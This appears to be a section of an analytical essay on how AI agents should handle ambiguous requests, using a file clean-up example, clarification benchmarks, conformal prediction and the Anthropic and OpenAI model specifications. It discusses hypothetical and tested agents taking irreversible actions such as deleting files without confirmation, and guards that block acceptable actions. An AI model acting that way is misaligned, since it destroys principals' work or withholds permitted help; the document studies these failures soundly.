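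Some models ask good questions when a test requires them. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 coding agents on programming tasks from which goals or technical requirements had been removed, or in which precise terms had been replaced with vague ones. GPT-5-Coder asked about 66 per cent of the missing requirements in its first reply and had clarified 95 per cent by the end of the conversation. It needed about 1.5 turns on average to obtain each one, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4.

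Sikes and Sreedharan reported in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026) that open-weight models asked no questions when told to identify a person's hidden goals in planning problems. Prompting the models to ask questions first greatly improved their answers on some kinds of problem, but not all.

Dutta and colleagues got a better balance from a more detailed prompt, which they wrote after reviewing 600 conversations for recurring mistakes. On AmbigQA, it reduced wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.68 per conversation, with accuracy at 64.7 per cent and an average length of 2.1 turns. The simple instruction to ask reduced wrong assumptions much more. The detailed prompt may suit factual questions, where the user can easily correct a wrong answer, but 0.68 wrong assumptions per conversation would be far too many for an agent with permission to delete files.

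## Rules that combine commitment with uncertainty

A model told to ask more often still has to decide when it has asked enough and what to do with the doubt that remains. Several rules let an agent commit at some points and return to its credences at others. Each can start from the file assistant's usual credences of 0.6 in deletion, 0.3 in archiving and 0.1 in renaming.

### Asking until nothing important is open

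Lin and colleagues sketch one rule in an appendix. The assistant keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and lists the points that the conversation hasn't settled. For each point $s$, it estimates how much its answer $y$ would change depending on how that point turned out. It asks about the points whose impact exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and when there are none left, it carries out the likeliest hypothesis:

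$$S = \{s : \text{Impact}(s,y) > \tau\}, \qquad \text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{ask about } S & \text{if } S \text{ is not empty,} \\ \text{carry out } \arg\max_h P(h) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The assistant asks whether to delete, archive or rename the files because the answer determines what it should do with them. If the answer is clear, its payoff is 10 minus the penalty for asking. It wouldn't ask what to call the archive folder, because the name hardly affects the result.

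The rule doesn't weigh the alternatives by their probability. When the assistant's credence in deletion is 0.999, the answer is worth only about 0.07 to it, but it still asks as long as it counts the other hypotheses as plausible. It also asks when the penalty for asking is 5, although archiving at once would be better. If the principal never replies, the assistant never acts.

A more dangerous problem is that Lin and colleagues define impact as change in the answer rather than as harm. Suppose the principal wants 399 of 400 files deleted, and the remaining file is a signed contract. Deleting 399 files and deleting 400 are almost the same answer, so the assistant deletes the contract without asking. Measuring impact in payoffs would fix this but bring the rule close to calculating the value of information. In the accompanying pseudocode, the assistant carries out a confirmed hypothesis instead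 of the most likely one. That would protect the contract if "confirmed" meant that the principal had approved the list of files.

The rule does better when the principal wants something that isn't on the list. After each reply, the assistant removes the hypotheses the reply contradicts, adds any new ones the reply suggests, and writes a new answer. If the principal replies "none of those, send them to the accountant", the assistant can do it. If the assistant misreads a reply, it can still remove the true hypothesis, as in Ling and colleagues' shopping assistant.

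The rule works only if the assistant notices which points are open, and Su and Cardie found that models are often poor at this. Lin and colleagues tested a prompted version of the rule that avoided wrong commitments in a small trial, but they call the full rule a starting point for design, not a complete solution.

### Committing only to steps that can be undone

An assistant can also let the type of step decide how it reasons:

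1. Accept the likeliest hypothesis and make a plan for it.
2. Before each step, check whether the assistant could undo that step by itself.
3. If it could, take the step. If not, compare all the available actions using every credence.

The file assistant accepts that its principal wants deletion. It lists the old files, picks out duplicates and moves everything into a staging folder, keeping a log of where each file came from. Because the next step, deletion, can't be undone, the assistant goes back to its credences. It finds that deleting is worth −16 and archiving 8, so it moves the staged files to the archive.

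If the principal wanted the files renamed, archiving them scores only 2, but the files still exist. This is what Bratman describes as acceptance in a context, where whether an action is reversible determines which context it belongs to.

If there is a backup, deletion is reversible, so the assistant deletes at a credence of 0.6. With the backup payoffs from the earlier example (10, 4 and 0), deleting is worth 7.2 on average, while archiving is still worth 8. The rule therefore doesn't always lead to the best action, but the loss here is only 0.8, compared with 24 for the best-hypothesis policy when there is no backup.

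Undoing a step also takes work. If staging the files saves one unit of work when the hypothesis is right and takes three units to reverse when it is wrong, staging is worthwhile only above a credence of 0.75. An assistant that stages them at 0.6 wastes effort on average, though it won't do lasting harm.

The rule fails badly if the assistant misjudges what it can undo. Moving a file is reversible, but moving 400 files without a log may not be. A staging folder isn't safe if a nightly job empties it. A program that reads one of the files will break as soon as the file moves, and moving it back won't recover whatever the program failed to record while the file was gone. Agents can also take an irreversible step before they notice anything wrong, as some did in Liu and colleagues' tests. The check in the second step therefore has to run every time, not only when the assistant is unsure.

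### Sets of hypotheses with a known error rate

The rule of Lin and colleagues leaves "plausible" undefined. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives it a definition with a guarantee attached.

Suppose the designer has 99 earlier requests and has since found out what each principal wanted. For each request, the designer looks up the credence that the assistant gave to the true hypothesis and subtracts it from 1. The result is a score that is high when the truth surprised the assistant. Let $q$ be the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new request, the assistant keeps the set

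$$C = \{h : P(h) \ge 1-q\}.$$

If the new request is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. The score therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than $q$, so $C$ has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth. This holds even if the credences are inaccurate. If the assistant is habitually overconfident, $q$ will be larger, which makes the sets bigger.

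*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that applies this method to a language model's suggestions for a robot's next action. The robot carries out the suggestion if only one is left in the set, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

With $q$ at 0.75, the file assistant keeps every hypothesis with a credence of at least 0.25. Both deletion and archiving qualify, so it asks. If $q$ were 0.45, only deletion would qualify, and the assistant would delete the files without asking. If $q$ were 0.3, no hypothesis would qualify, and a sensible designer would have the assistant ask then too.

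#### What the guarantee covers

The 90 per cent is an average over all requests, including those where the assistant asks. Suppose one request in five leaves a single hypothesis in the set, and all the errors fall among those requests. Half of the actions the assistant takes without asking would then rest on a false hypothesis, and the guarantee would still hold.

Even a 90 per cent chance of being right about this particular request wouldn't justify deleting, which would then be worth only 3.5, against 8 for archiving. The designer chooses the error rate, and the method doesn't tie it to the harm an error would do. When the set contains only one hypothesis and that hypothesis is wrong, the assistant acts exactly like a best-hypothesis agent and has no sign that it is wrong.

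The guarantee also requires new requests to resemble the ones used for calibration. A new principal or an update to the model that produces the credences could break the guarantee. If the assistant's list leaves out the true intention for more than one request in ten, sets drawn from that list can't contain it 90 per cent of the time, so the list has to include "none of these" as an option.

#### Asking whether the request supports only one reading

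A more recent system also stops an agent from choosing among several readings of a request, but it isn't calibrated and offers no guarantee. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents a guard program that inspects each action before an agent carries it out. The guard uses a language model to look for evidence in the user's request, the tools' documentation and the record of earlier steps. It checks that the tool suits the task, that the action's details come from that evidence, and that the action reflects the only reading the evidence supports. For example, if a user says only to "handle" some overdue tickets, the agent shouldn't just pay them.

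The researchers compared their guard with a language model that simply judged whether each action was acceptable, running both on 11 models. On runs where the agent had departed from the user's intent, the guard's error rate was 2.1 per cent on one benchmark, compared with 44.3 per cent for the simple judge. On a second benchmark, WorkBench, the rates were 18.7 and 32.4 per cent. The guard also interrupted only 13.0 per cent of successful WorkBench runs, while the simple judge interrupted 31.2 per cent. These figures combine all three checks, so they don't show how well the guard detects an unsupported reading.

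The guard would stop the file assistant from deleting anything, because "clean up" supports two other readings. It would presumably block archiving for the same reason, even though archiving does reasonably well whatever the principal wants. A rule that requires a single supported reading, like one that makes the agent ask whenever a conformal set has two members, makes no exception for an action that is good enough under all the supported readings.

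### Drawing a hypothesis at random

In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, an agent draws one hypothesis at random, each with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it. The agent does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, updates its credences on the result, and draws again for the next decision.

This suits an assistant that writes a weekly project summary. Suppose the principal likes the usual layout 60 per cent of the time. The assistant has thought of a new layout, and has a credence of 0.3 that the principal would like it 90 per cent of the time and 0.7 that they would like it only 10 per cent of the time. A best-hypothesis agent assumes that the new layout is bad and never tries it, so it never finds out. A full-credence agent that considers one week at a time doesn't try it either, because the new layout has only a 34 per cent chance of pleasing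 the principal that week.

With Thompson sampling, the assistant tries the new layout in about three weeks out of ten. If the principal likes it the first time, the assistant's credence that the new layout is better rises from 0.3 to about 0.79. If they don't, they have received one disappointing summary, but the credence falls to about 0.05 and the assistant will rarely try that layout again.

A full-credence agent that planned for a hundred weeks would also experiment. Trying the new layout once loses an average of 0.26 liked summaries. If the assistant then stuck with whichever layout looked better, it could expect about 4.5 more liked summaries over the other 99 weeks. Thompson sampling gets much of this benefit without planning ahead.

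This rule would be a terrible way to decide what to do with the old files. The assistant would delete them with a probability of 0.6, archive them with 0.3 and rename them with 0.1. Its expected payoff would be about −7, which is better than the best-hypothesis agent's −16 only because it sometimes archives the files by luck. Experimenting is worthwhile when a bad result improves later choices, but here a bad result destroys the files those choices would concern. Over three such clean-ups with unchanged credences, the chance of at least one deletion would rise to 94 per cent.

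Thompson sampling works well only if the assistant sees how the principal reacts, many similar decisions lie ahead, and no single mistake would be very harmful. Its randomness also makes the assistant hard to predict, though this matters little when the assistant is choosing the layout of a summary.

### Announcing the hypothesis and what would withdraw it

An assistant that has accepted a hypothesis can tell its principal what the hypothesis is and what would make it stop acting on it. It might write, "I think you want these files deleted, because nobody has opened them since March. I'll delete them on Friday unless you object, someone opens one, or the backup fails." Before each step, it checks whether any of these has happened, and if so, it drops the hypothesis and goes back to relying on its credences.

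This puts Paglieri's idea of accepting "*p* if *q*" into practice. The stopping conditions give the assistant reasons to stop even when the principal isn't paying attention. They have to be events that the assistant can observe while it still accepts the hypothesis, so a condition like "unless I turn out to be wrong" would be useless.

If Friday comes and the principal hasn't replied, their silence is some evidence for deletion, but it may be weaker than it looks. Suppose the principal would certainly say nothing if the assistant were right. If it were wrong, there is an 80 per cent chance that they would read the message in time and object. After hearing nothing, the assistant's credence in deletion is

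$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.88.$$

This is still well below the 63/65 at which deleting becomes better than archiving. Silence would justify deletion only if the principal caught mistakes more than 95 per cent of the time. Few people read their messages that reliably, so the assistant should announce a plan to archive the files and delete them only if the principal approves.

When the assistant is wrong, how well this rule works depends on its stopping conditions. If the principal is on holiday and none of the other conditions occurs, the assistant acts as a best-hypothesis agent would have, a few days later. When the assistant withdraws a hypothesis, it also has to undo the work based on it. For example, if it drops the deletion hypothesis on Thursday, it should cancel the job scheduled for Friday.

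### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is a long document about how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It plays a central part in training them, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on its intentions for them. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should always try to identify "the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want" (quoted in TechBriefly's *Anthropic revises Claude’s constitution with 80 new pages of AI ethics*, 2026).

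Taken alone, this is the first half of the best-hypothesis policy. But choosing the most plausible interpretation doesn't commit Claude to acting on it whatever the possible harm. The same sentence also calls for balancing several considerations, including the user's immediate desires and long-term flourishing. A person who most plausibly wants an empty folder also has a lasting interest in not losing their work, so Claude could decide to archive the files for that reason. That would weigh the principal's different interests under one interpretation without giving any weight to less plausible interpretations, and the quoted sentence doesn't specify how much weight those should get.

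The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a case much like the file example, in which an assistant misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file. OpenAI has since replaced this version, but it explains the reasoning in detail. When a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. When it acts on the user's behalf, it should be cautious and limit the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

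An expected cost is an average over hypotheses, so here OpenAI asked for something close to full-credence reasoning, but only about irreversible harm. This is much like the rule that an agent should return to its full credences before irreversible steps. OpenAI also recommended making backups, doing trial runs and recording how to reverse each action, and preferred steps that the assistant could reverse without the user's help. If doubts remained, the assistant was to make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios. In the file assistant's case, this last instruction describes archiving better than any rule that has the assistant wait for a single hypothesis.

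The 2025 text also describes a way for the assistant to announce its hypothesis. For long jobs, the assistant and the user agree on a scope: what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. In one example, an assistant planning a trip to London says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, states a budget of $4,000 and asks for corrections before booking anything. Every scope also has a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. Under the Friday message, by contrast, the assistant may proceed if the user doesn't reply.

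OpenAI wanted the assistant to avoid trivial questions and to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person, which amounts to a prior over hypotheses. Too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. The text left the model to judge when to stop asking, whereas a conformal method would set a probability threshold.

In another example, a user explicitly asks the assistant to delete promotional emails from the last six months. The recommended reply offers to archive them instead and asks if that is all right. This is more cautious than the payoffs in the file example would justify. If the instruction raised the assistant's credence that the user wants deletion to 0.99, deleting would be worth 9.35 and archiving 8. The caution makes more sense if the assistant is mainly unsure which emails count as promotional, because the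 word "delete" doesn't settle that.

#### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should now cover every reading of an ambiguous question if possible. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

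In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may predict what a user would choose after more thought and raise it with them, but it shouldn't treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". An agent could follow this guidance and still act on its most likely hypothesis about what the user wants now, but it couldn't override the user's request based on a guess about what they would want after more thought.

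The new version also requires models to support correction and shutdown, so their willingness to stop doesn't depend on uncertainty alone. However, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that a Claude model thought it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

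When a user sets the principle aside, an agent that weighs its hypotheses gets evidence about payoffs, but not about which files the user wants gone. If the file assistant's principal wrote "don't worry about side effects", the assistant could reasonably lower its estimate of how much a mistaken deletion would matter to them. But even if it lowered that estimate to zero, deleting would be worth 6 and archiving would still be worth 8.
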